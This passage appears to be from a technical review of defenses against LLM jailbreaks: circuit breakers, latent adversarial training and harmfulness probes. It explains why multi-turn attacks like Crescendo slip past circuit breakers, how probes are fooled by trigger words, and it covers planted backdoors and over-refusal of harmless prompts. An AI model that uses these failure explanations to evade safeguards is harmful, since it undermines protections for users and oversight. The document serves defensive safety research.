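RR did hinder the red-teamers. Several reported that one garbled reply spoiled the rest of the conversation and forced them to start again. But harmless conversations could trigger it too. One red-teamer recalled that the answer to a general question about what doctors do could turn into gibberish once it mentioned disease.

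### Why 54.2% and 3.8% are hard to compare

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft tested the public circuit-broken Llama-3-8B and the original, undefended model with Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually over a conversation and needs no access to the weights. They chose ten harmful objectives and planned 20 attempts at each, with up to ten turns and ten retries per attempt. Another language model judged the answers. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the circuit-broken one.

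The 54.2% is much higher than the 3.8% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same model, but the two tests also differed in their attacks, requests and judges, not only in the number of turns. The 3.8% is an average over ten settings, including plain requests that the original model already refused most of the time. The 54.2% comes from one strong attack that adapts to the model's replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their judges sometimes counted answers as successful jailbreaks when those answers did not meet the study's own definition.

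A fairer comparison is between each figure and the undefended model's result in the same test. In the original tests, circuit breakers cut the average ASR from 38.1% to 3.8%, or by nine tenths. Against Crescendo they cut it from 64.2% to 54.2%, or by about a sixth. With at most 200 attempts on each model, a ten-point gap is close to the limit of what chance could produce. The number of scored attempts must be below 200, because 20 per objective would give only multiples of 5%, and the published rates include 7.1% and 38.5%. The circuit-broken model's ASR ranged from 7.1% to 94.4% across objectives. Compared with the undefended model, the rate fell from 56% to 7% for one weapon and rose from 53% to 63% for another.

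RR looked better in a test by Lu and colleagues, who retrained Llama-3-8B with the original single-turn data and also attacked it with Crescendo. RR lowered the ASR from 34% to 18%. They used a different attacking model, different requests and a different judge, any of which could explain the disagreement. By either estimate, circuit breakers give some protection in conversations, but much less than against single prompts.

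### The same answer with more or less of the conversation

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful conversations in depth. They carried out these attacks by hand to make sure each met their definition of success. All five worked on both the circuit-broken model and the original.

The analysis holds the final harmful answer fixed and varies how much of the conversation precedes it. The model processes this answer without generating any new text, first after only the last user message, then with the previous turn (one user message and the model's reply) added, and so on back to the start of the conversation. Because the model attends to the preceding text, the same words can have different activations each time.

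They trained a probe, a small neural network with two hidden layers, to classify those activations. For training data, they used 2,400 exchanges from each of the two sets used to build circuit breakers, the harmful set and the retain set. Each token in an answer supplied one example, a vector of 4,096 numbers labeled by the set it came from. They took the vectors from layer 20 of the circuit-broken model, where RR acts, and from the last layer of the original model. On held-out single-turn examples, the probe's accuracy was 0.999 on the circuit-broken model and 0.997 on the original.

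They then measured the share of the final answer that the probe labels harmful:

share(k) = tokens labeled harmful when the model sees the last k turns ÷ all tokens in the answer

If an answer has 200 tokens and the probe labels 150 of them harmful when the model is given only the last turn, share(1) is 75%. If the probe labels only 50 of them harmful when the model is also given the turn before, share(2) is 25%, even though the answer is unchanged. In the earlier two-number example, a token would lose its harmful label if its activation moved from (3, 1) to (1, 1), because its score would fall from 3 to −1.

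On both models, the share tended to fall as the conversation grew, usually most sharply with the second turn, the one just before the final exchange. With the whole conversation as input, the answer's activations were closer to the retain set's than to the harmful set's. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest may lie outside the range of the harmful training examples.

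One proposed explanation for why multi-turn attacks get past circuit breakers is that each message lacks explicit harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a region associated with harmless text. The model complies, and its reply becomes part of the context for the next message. On this account, the model has everything it needs to produce the harmful answer by the last turn, but its activations still resemble harmless ones and trigger neither its refusal training nor its circuit breakers.

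### What the controls rule out

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether the final answers were simply too mild for the probe to recognize as harmful. They replaced the whole conversation with a bare request for the harmful content and kept the answer as it was. The share of tokens labeled harmful rose substantially in every case, so the wording of the answers can't explain the low shares. In a two-dimensional plot of the circuit-broken model's activations, the answer's tokens mostly overlapped with the retain set after the full conversation but moved toward the harmful set after the bare request.

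Another possibility is that the model handles text differently when it appears as its own earlier replies. They tested this by putting the entire history, including those replies, into a single user message. The share hardly changed, and the circuit-broken model still produced a harmful answer in four of the five cases. So the content mattered, while the division into turns and the markers that show who wrote what made almost no difference. "Multi-turn" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the problem, since a single long prompt with the same content can have the same effect.

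Bullwinkel and colleagues also masked the model's earlier replies, so that the tokens of the final answer could not draw on them directly. In some conversations this raised the share labeled harmful, which means that the earlier replies had helped make the answer look harmless. In others it had little effect, so earlier replies can't be the whole explanation. In those cases, they suspect that the user's messages are mainly responsible.

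None of these runs included unrelated harmless turns before an openly harmful request, so they don't show whether a longer input lowers the share regardless of its content. The masking result is some evidence that length alone is not enough, since masking raised the share in some conversations without changing the input's length.

### How far the explanation goes

The experiment shows that context changes the activations behind a fixed answer, enough that a probe that was almost perfect on single exchanges misclassified them. It is weaker evidence that this change is why circuit breakers fail. All five conversations were successful attacks, so the analysis could not test whether failed attacks have a higher share of tokens labeled harmful, as they should if this explanation is right. A causal test would alter the activations directly, for instance by moving them back toward the harmful region,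 and check whether the circuit breaker then trips.

It is also unclear what the probe learned. The harmful set and the retain set differ in topic and style as well as in harm, so a classifier could reach 0.999 without detecting harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the falling share may partly reflect some other difference between the training texts and the conversations. This may not matter much for a defense built on the same two sets, because RR may fail to disrupt a conversation's activations if they look unlike the harmful training examples for any reason.

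Context also seems to affect how larger models represent concepts other than harmfulness. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) looks for a direction that separates true from false answers in Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the direction to general yes/no questions, asked both on their own and after a short exchange in which the model deliberately gives wrong answers. They included both to keep the direction from simply tracking whichever answer the model is expected to give. For each question, they then measured a margin, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. If the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the margin is 3. If the scores swap, the margin is −3, and the direction ranks the wrong answer above the correct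 one.

Lampinen and colleagues found such reversals when they gave the model a conversation in which an AI makes increasingly strange claims about chakras and about itself. The margin on questions about those subjects turned negative, while the margin on general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy also fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. Conversations written by another model had much the same effect as ones the model had taken part in, which matches the finding that it hardly matters who wrote the earlier replies. Stories clearly presented as fiction had far less effect.

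The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion version. If harmfulness behaves the same way, results on 8-billion-parameter models could understate the problem in larger ones. But Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations and did not test harmfulness or any safety defense.

### Harm that remains visible in another direction

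When a probe trained on single exchanges classifies an activation as harmless, the activation may still contain a signal of harm that a different probe could detect. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) used three automated multi-turn attacks to look for such a signal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They read the activations at the end of the user's message, before the model begins to answer.

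Each direction was the average activation on harmful examples minus the average on harmless examples. One direction came from single requests and another from the final turns of whole conversations. The examples were based on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, so that the subtraction would cancel out the topic. The directions were then tested on other goals.

The direction taken from conversations separated harmful from harmless cases better in later turns than in early ones, and best when the model's input included the full history. But this direction often differed from the one taken from single requests. Suppose the single-request direction is (1, 0) and the conversation direction is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine of 0.6. An activation that moves 5 units along the conversation direction moves by (3, 4), and a probe that measures only the single-request direction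 detects 3 of those 5 units.

This suggests that the harm signal is still present in conversations and that a defense trained on them might find it. But the directions differed between attacks, so training on one attack may not be enough for the others. Husieva and Alvarez compared attack conversations with ordinary dialogues, so their directions may partly capture the style of an attack instead of harm. They note that the separation may also rise because later messages are more explicit. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not test any defenses.

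They also found that compressing a conversation into one message generally made harm harder to separate, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues saw almost no change. The results are compatible because one concerns the end of the user's message and the other concerns the tokens of the answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that, in the jailbreaks it analyzes on three models, activations often start close to the harmless region at the end of the prompt and then drift toward the harmful region as the model writes. A circuit breaker could then trigger later in the answer. In the five conversations from Microsoft, by contrast, the probe classified most of the finished answer as harmless.

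### Retraining with answers from multi-turn attacks

If RR's harmful set is too narrow, it can be widened. Lu and colleagues used an automated multi-turn attack to collect answers from DeepSeek's chat model and added those that HarmBench's classifier labeled harmful to RR's original training data. The table compares this version of RR with their own method, X-Boundary, on Llama-3-8B. PHTest and OKTest are collections of harmless requests, and lower figures are better throughout.

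| | Original model | RR, single-turn data | RR, multi-turn answers added | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, attack used to collect the added answers | 58.5% | 36.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| ASR, attack built from templates | 25.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| ASR, Crescendo | 34.0% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Harmless requests refused, PHTest | 13.7% | 26.0% | 52.0% | 28.7% |
| Harmless requests refused, OKTest | 9.0% | 16.0% | 27.7% | 14.0% |

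The added answers made RR much more effective, including against the two attacks that were not used to produce training data. But the model refused more than half of the harmless requests in PHTest, twice as many as with single-turn data. Refusals on PHTest rose even more on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, from 4% to 64%. Lu and colleagues warn that refusals on this scale make a low ASR hard to trust.

X-Boundary kept nearly all of the protection while refusing far fewer harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B it refused 8% of PHTest, and its ASR against the attack that produced the added answers was 25%, compared with 23.5% for RR and 71.5% for the original model. The improvement was less complete on Llama-3-8B, where it still refused PHTest prompts twice as often as the undefended model.

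Lu and colleagues' training data bears on Microsoft's explanation. They paired each added answer with a single-turn request, not with the conversation that had produced it, so the added harmful examples contained no earlier turns. RR still improved greatly in conversations. If context alone had moved the answers out of RR's reach, this training would probably have helped much less. Multi-turn attacks may also produce kinds of answers that the original harmful set did not cover. General caution accounts for some of the improvement, but probably not most of it, because X-Boundary matched RR's results on Llama-3-8B with far fewer refusals.

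The two small reasoning models, on which RR had barely reduced the ASR for single requests, were also harder to protect in conversations. On the Llama-based model, RR with the added answers reduced the ASR of the same attack only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary reduced it to 34%. On the Qwen-based model, RR with the added answers reduced it from 79% to 54%, and X-Boundary reduced it to 43.5%.

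Other researchers have since tested X-Boundary on attacks it was not trained on. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. With one attempt per attack, X-Boundary reduced the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B from 62.1% to 18.1%. It protected best against hacking, fraud and weapons, and least against harmful speech, adult content and risky advice in regulated fields. Song and colleagues wrote the user's messages in advance. A person who can respond to the model's replies, as the red-teamers did in 2024, would probably succeed more often.

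## Latent adversarial training against failures it was not trained on

Circuit breakers protect best against harm that resembles their training examples, and developers can't collect an example of every future attack. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well while its hidden activations are perturbed, which is meant to protect against other failures without new examples. Adam Jermyn discussed the idea in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) as a response to models that behave well only because they recognize that they are in training.

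LAT helps against many attacks it was not trained on. But in a 2026 test that tried five kinds of attack on each harmful request, for 94% of the requests at least one kind worked, the same rate as for circuit breakers.

### The inner search and the outer correction

Casper and colleagues divide a model into two parts. The layers up to a chosen point, f, turn an input into activations, and the remaining layers, g, turn those activations into an output. LAT then solves

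min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is the desired output and δᵢ is the perturbation added to the activations. The loss L is high when the model's output is far from yᵢ. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss with that perturbation in place. Both steps follow gradients. The inner step couldn't do this if it perturbed text instead of activations, because words can't change by small amounts.

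The bound ε limits the length of the perturbation. Suppose a model uses the two-number probe's rule and refuses a request when 2h₁ + h₂ − 4 is above 0. It refuses the malware request at (3, 1), which scores 3, but answers the harmful request written as a story at (2, −0.5), which scores −0.5. The model is then trained with LAT on the malware request alone, with ε = 1.9. The inner step finds a perturbation of about (−1.7, −0.85), which moves the activation to (1.3, 0.15) and lowers the score to −1.25. The outer step changes the rule until the model refuses everywhere within 1.9 of (3, 1). The story's activation is 1.8 from that point, so the model now refuses the story too, although it was not trained on it.

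The harmless baking question at (1, 1) is 2.0 away. With a slightly larger bound, the model would learn to refuse it too, and with a bound of 1, the story would lie outside the protected region. In real models, Casper and colleagues found it hard to interpret the size of the bound or choose it in a principled way. They also kept each perturbed activation within the range of values in the current batch so that the search would not reach meaningless states.

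The choice of layer determines how abstract the perturbed information is and how many layers are left to correct the damage. Casper and colleagues got their best results from early layers, such as layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) likewise advises against very late layers.

### What has to be true of real inputs

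LAT relies on the idea that many different prompts lead to similar internal states. If so, protecting the area around one state protects against prompts that nobody has thought of. The argument works for a new harmful prompt x′ if some training prompt x satisfies, roughly,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε

and if the inner search is good enough to find the failures in that region. This is only a rough guide, because a prompt has one vector per token and two prompts of different lengths have no simple distance between them. A model may also generalize somewhat beyond the region it trained on. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that training on adversarial additions to a prompt can protect against quadratically longer ones.

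Casper and colleagues note that real inputs can't produce every possible activation. They see this as an advantage, because searching over activations can find a failure even if no one knows which prompt would cause it. The drawback is that training may target activations that never occur and miss harmful ones that real prompts produce.

### Held-out attacks and hidden triggers

Casper and colleagues compared LAT on three tasks with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the input (for text, the input vectors). Before training, they planted backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off) in the models. Neither method used the triggers in training.

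LAT's clearest success was with images. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, it improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack absent from training by 68% more than adversarial training did. On DeBERTa, a text classifier trained to spot descriptions of injuries, the advantage was only about 1%.

On Llama-2-7B the results were mixed. LAT was better than adversarial training at making the model forget harmful text from one dataset but no better on another. It removed backdoors better in one experiment and worse in the other, and in some configurations both methods strengthened the backdoor. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so this work supports the general idea more than its use in chatbots.

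Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did test jailbreaks, using a targeted version of LAT. In the original version, the inner step looks for any perturbation that spoils the desired answer. In the targeted version, it looks for one that produces a specific harmful answer r in place of a refusal c:

L_attack = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

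L_defense = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

Both probabilities are computed with the perturbation in place. The inner step minimizes the first loss, and the outer step minimizes the second. If a perturbation raises the harmful answer's probability to 0.8 and lowers the refusal's to 0.1, the defense loss is 2.30 + 1.61 = 3.91. If training then brings these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.16. Another term keeps the model's behavior on harmless conversations close to the original.

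The perturbations act only on the prompt's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate bound for each layer. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on three versions of Llama-3-8B: the original model, the model after refusal training alone, and the model after refusal training with LAT.

| Kind of input | Access it needs | Original | Refusal training | With LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
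| Plain harmful request | Chat | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts refined by another model | Chat | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Opening words of the answer supplied | Control of the answer's start | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Prompts optimized on the model, older method | Weights | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Prompts optimized on the model, newer method | Weights | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Very long prompts, partly optimized | Weights | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

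None of these attacks was used in training. The model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests. Training for the model in the last column also perturbed the input vectors, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden-layer perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues tested input-vector training separately on Llama-2, where adding LAT gave the best average protection. Untargeted LAT did much worse than targeted LAT against supplied opening words and one kind of optimized prompt.

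Their backdoor experiment is a purer test of unforeseen inputs, since the trigger could be any string. They took five models with planted backdoors and trained them without the triggers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. On one of the five, the score with the trigger present was −12.9 before this training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with LAT. LAT improved on ordinary training in all five models and lowered MMLU scores by less than about one point. The training data helped, though, because it contained the general kind of harm that the trigger released.

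LAT does not seem to delete the harmful abilities. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them on two of the forgotten examples. This recovered 75% of the lost performance on average without LAT and 60% with it.

### Independent retests

Other researchers found LAT harder to use and less protective. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (*MixAT*, 2025) ran seven kinds of test on 40 harmful requests. At least one test succeeded for 90% of the requests on the original Llama-3-8B, 40% on the LAT version that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, and 67.5% on a version that Dékány and colleagues retrained with the public code. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, LAT lowered the success rate from 100% to 75%.

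The researchers found no good LAT setting for Zephyr-7B, a model with little safety training. With one version of LAT, attacks still succeeded on 97.5% of requests. Another version lowered this to 52.5% but cut the MMLU score from 56% to 23%, slightly worse than guessing. The test used only 40 requests, so small differences in attack success mean little, but the gap between these two versions is large.

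In the retest, the released Llama-3-8B model answered only 64% of XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding requests, compared with 98% for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 99.8% on harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote for them. As with circuit breakers, the result depended heavily on the choice of harmless requests.

### LAT and circuit breakers on the same attacks

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to refuse coherently even while its activations are perturbed, whereas representation rerouting (RR) doesn't train it toward any particular reply. When a LAT model fails on a harmless request, it is therefore more likely to give a readable refusal than gibberish.

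Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct comparison in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They attacked both kinds of model on 100 harmful requests, made several attempts at each request and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. All figures are for Llama-3-8B.

| Kind of input | Access it needs | Original | LAT | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
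| Prompts optimized on the model | Weights | 39% | 9% | 3% |
| Prompts refined by another model | Chat | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| Many random variations of the request | Chat | 99% | 0% | 56% |
| Plain request, sampled repeatedly | Chat | 33% | 1% | 13% |
| Varied prompts from a text-generating model | Chat | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Any of the five | | 100% | 94% | 94% |

LAT did far better than circuit breakers against attackers who tried many times with small changes. This fits the earlier finding that circuit breakers act more weakly on text with unusual formatting. Circuit breakers did slightly better against optimized and refined prompts, and they preserved more of the model's ability. LAT lowered the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 53.0% to 48.5%, while the model with circuit breakers scored 53.3%.

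The human red-teamers in the 2024 test also had more success against LAT than against RR. RR therefore generalizes better to attacks by people who adapt to the model's replies, while LAT generalizes better to large numbers of small random changes.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) combines the two methods to protect models whose weights are public, and cites a benchmark in which circuit breakers were the best existing defense against tampering. Tampering is a different problem from unfamiliar inputs because the attacker retrains the model.

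Because LAT works through refusal, it may depend heavily on how the model represents refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-2-7B's activations on harmful and harmless requests. After LAT, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between the two, up from 54%. An attacker with the model's weights can suppress such a direction. When Abbas and colleagues suppressed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model still refused 17% of harmful requests, the original 20% and a model trained on perturbed input vectors 38%. The gap between the first two could be chance, but LAT clearly gave no extra protection in this test. It did somewhat better when the direction came from another model, which is closer to what an attacker who can't study the target would have to use.

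### Covering more of the real inputs

The 94% failure rate suggests that real prompts often lie outside the region LAT covers. Hu and colleagues write that errors can arise because the training prompts represent real prompts poorly, or because the search misses the worst perturbation around each training prompt. They argue that existing methods address the second problem and neglect the first, so a translated or simply reworded prompt can still bypass the defense.

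The results of *MixAT* support this. It perturbs the input vectors of both plain and persuasively reworded requests during training, which places the protected regions in different parts of the space. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests when training perturbed only plain requests, and on 70% when it used reworded requests without perturbations. Combining the two methods reduced this to 25%, even though most of the attacks were absent from training. However, the resulting model answered only 40% of XSTest's harmless requests.

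Hu and colleagues had another language model write 16 varied prompts for each harmful behavior, then trained on perturbed versions of those prompts' input vectors. The share of requests broken by any of the five attacks fell to 36% on Llama-3-8B and 18% on Qwen2.5-14B. Without the perturbations, the varied prompts protected well against similar prompts (23% of requests broken) but poorly against random variations (88%), so both parts were needed. Some of the improvement arose because the training prompts came from the same technique as the hardest test prompts. Natural prompts from a new source could well break a larger share of requests.

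A more radical approach leaves all harmful requests out of the training data. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies targeted LAT to statements from a personality questionnaire. The inner step pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements, and the outer step trains it to keep disagreeing. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that training on such traits gives robustness comparable to earlier methods with a thousandth of the examples (standard LAT needs more than 150,000). If other researchers reproduce this, it would be good evidence that the protection can come from something more general than the harms in the training set.

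## Harmfulness probes on datasets they were not trained on

Probes leave the model unchanged, so they can't garble its answers or reduce its abilities, as retraining sometimes does. But they learn only from labeled examples, and can classify those correctly without detecting harm. In 2025, researchers found that probes with near-perfect scores on familiar datasets missed most of the harmful prompts in others. Probes trained on more varied data have done much better, though they still miss many harmful prompts when set to raise few false alarms.

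### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports on probes trained on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another, with at most 500 from each. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary where the gap between the two groups is widest. Its input was the last token's activation at the model's last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets.

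One set of probes was trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTailsEval and everyday instructions from Alpaca. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.5% on held-out prompts to 29.0% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench, a collection of short harmful instructions. Both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy equals recall, the share of harmful prompts the probe flagged. A probe that flags nothing would score 0% on them, so a score below 50% does not mean the probe did worse than guessing.

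Reading a different layer did not help much.

| Model | Familiar prompts, last layer | AdvBench, first layer | AdvBench, middle layer | AdvBench, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.6% | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

First-layer probes still scored between 94% and 98% on familiar prompts. The model has barely begun processing the text at that layer, so simple features of the wording must have been enough to tell the training datasets apart.

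Wang and colleagues withdrew the paper in November 2025 because of errors in the experimental procedure, posted a new version in December, and published it in a conference volume in July 2026.

### Word counts, harmless rewrites and paraphrases

Three experiments tested what the probes had learned. The first used classifiers trained only on how often words and short phrases occur in a prompt. These classifiers did nearly as well as the probes on prompts from the training datasets. The probes' high scores there are therefore no evidence that they learned anything beyond word and phrase frequencies, though this doesn't prove that they relied on the same words.

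In the second experiment, a language model rewrote harmful prompts by replacing dangerous terms with harmless words that looked or sounded similar, such as "book" for "bomb", while keeping the sentence structure the same. A probe that detects harm should let these rewrites pass. On AdvBench, accuracy fell from 99.5% on the original prompts to 20.6% on the rewrites, so the probe flagged about four out of five harmless rewrites.

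In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues paraphrased the rewrites to remove their instructional phrasing, and accuracy rose to 96.0%. They conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns and trigger words. Other kinds of classifier behaved similarly. On Gemma-3-4B, all of them scored between about 23% and 30% on the rewrites. On the paraphrases, a small neural network scored 90.2% and the support vector machine scored 82.7%.

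The rewrites are a slightly imperfect test because some substitutions produce strange text. One example given to the rewriting model changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes", which a language model might still associate with the original phrase. Some of the flags could therefore reflect a remaining trace of the harmful meaning, which the paraphrasing would also have removed.

The evidence about trigger words is easier to interpret. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

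### How format can stand in for harm

A small example shows how a probe can learn format from data that also contains harm. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The second is 3 for requests phrased as "write a guide to" and 0 for all others. In the training set, every harmful request has this phrasing and no harmless one does, so the only activations are (1, 3) and (0, 0). The support vector machine places its boundary halfway between them:

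score = harm + 3 × format − 5

The harmful requests score 1 + 9 − 5 = 5 and the harmless ones score −5. Format accounts for nine points of the ten-point difference because the two groups differ more in format than in harm. The probe's accuracy is 100% on these requests, but it can misclassify requests when harm and format no longer occur together.

| Request | Activation | First probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
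|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, phrased as a guide | (1, 3) | 5, flagged | 0.5, flagged |
| Harmless, phrased otherwise | (0, 0) | −5, passed | −0.5, passed |
| Harmful, phrased otherwise | (1, 0) | −4, missed | 0.5, flagged |
| Harmless, phrased as a guide | (0, 3) | 4, false alarm | −0.5, passed |

The first probe misses harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing and flags harmless ones with familiar phrasing. Paraphrasing a harmless guide moves it from (0, 3) to (0, 0), and the probe no longer flags it, as in the third experiment. Yet in every row, the first number correctly indicates whether the request is harmful. A probe trained on all four kinds of request uses that number because format no longer helps predict harm, and its score is harm − 0.5.

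The first probe also correctly ranks requests that lack the familiar phrasing, since the harmful ones score −4 and the harmless ones −5. On a test with only these requests, its AUROC would be 1 and its recall 0%.

### Other explanations for the collapse

Wang and colleagues report accuracies at a fixed threshold on test sets with only one class, and they give no AUROC, so their results can't show how much of the collapse a new threshold would repair. A threshold set on one dataset can block far more harmless prompts on another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe with an AUROC of 0.933 had a threshold set to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the test benchmark. A new threshold probably wouldn't repair everything, though, since AUROC also fell between datasets in Tsatsos's tests.

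Differences in prompt format could also explain some of the probes' poor performance on new datasets. If the harmful training prompts are mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly instructions, a probe can learn to treat instructions as harmless. It would then do badly on AdvBench, where the harmful prompts are instructions. A developer could fix this with better training data.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because different classifiers all failed in the same way. But those classifiers were all trained on the same narrow data, so the failures could come from the data rather than from probing. The researchers also plotted the activations and found the harmless rewrites close to the harmful originals. Such a plot shows only the directions in which activations vary most, and harmfulness could be represented along a direction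 with less variation.

When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, the models themselves answered correctly on at least 96.5% of HarmBench, 99.2% of AdvBench and 99.8% of two harmless datasets. This doesn't show that the judgment is already present at the last token of the prompt, since a model may compute it only when asked.

### A probe trained on 8,000 varied texts

The best evidence that probes can generalize comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which looked for interactions that could lead to significant harm, a property related to harmfulness. These include malicious requests but also innocent ones, such as a question about a medical emergency.

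The researchers trained on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o and tried to prevent shortcuts from the start. GPT-4o first invented pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations with the same topic and the same kind of user. It then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two messages in a pair as similar as possible. The texts varied in length, tone, style and language. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and many of those dominated by telltale words. Some cues remained, since a word-count classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, using words such as "crisis" to predict high stakes and "whiskers" to predict low stakes.

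Their best probes used the whole text. A probe that read only the last token, as in *False Sense of Security*, consistently did poorly. The main design was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token:

score = Σ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σ exp(q · xₛ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v measures the stakes and q determines the weights a, which add up to 1. If three tokens have stakes of 4, −1 and −1 and weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 3.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 3. A last-token probe with the same v would give −1 and miss the high-stakes first token.

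The six test datasets included medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and exchanges in which a model uses software tools. Their average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the synthetic training data, and their vocabulary was also very different.

The mean AUROC was 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, down from over 0.99 on synthetic test data. It was 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B. McKenzie and colleagues used samples from four of the datasets while developing the probes but held out the other two completely. On one of those, a multilingual collection of prompts meant to elicit harmful behavior, the AUROC was 0.90. On the other, the mental health posts, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models used for comparison.

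At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. These results therefore conflict less with the 2025 collapse than they appear to from the AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using such probes as a first filter that takes little compute and sends suspicious cases to a stronger model, a setup in which false alarms do less harm.

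Trigger words still caused errors. The probe flagged a question from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's score in serious situations.

The test was also easier than real traffic in one respect, because the researchers discarded cases that GPT-4o considered ambiguous. GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, and human reviewers agreed with its labels about 87% of the time overall but only 75% on the multilingual collection. High stakes may also be easier to detect than malicious intent, because the subject of a conversation often reveals them.

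Adding 32 labeled examples from a target dataset improved the probe, and with more examples, it outperformed every prompted language model in the study. An operator who can label some real traffic can therefore recover much of the lost performance.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is a closer comparison with the original collapse because it used malicious prompts and the same model. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary prompts and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. He trained a linear probe on all but one of the datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

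On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing. It fell to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. On three other models, the AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165. The largest drops were on models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, while the drop on Gemma-3-27B was about the same as on Llama-3.1-8B.

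The varied training data helped greatly on AdvBench and much less on HarmBench.

| Recall on Llama-3.1-8B, last layer | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one harmful and one harmless dataset | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Training on all datasets except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% |

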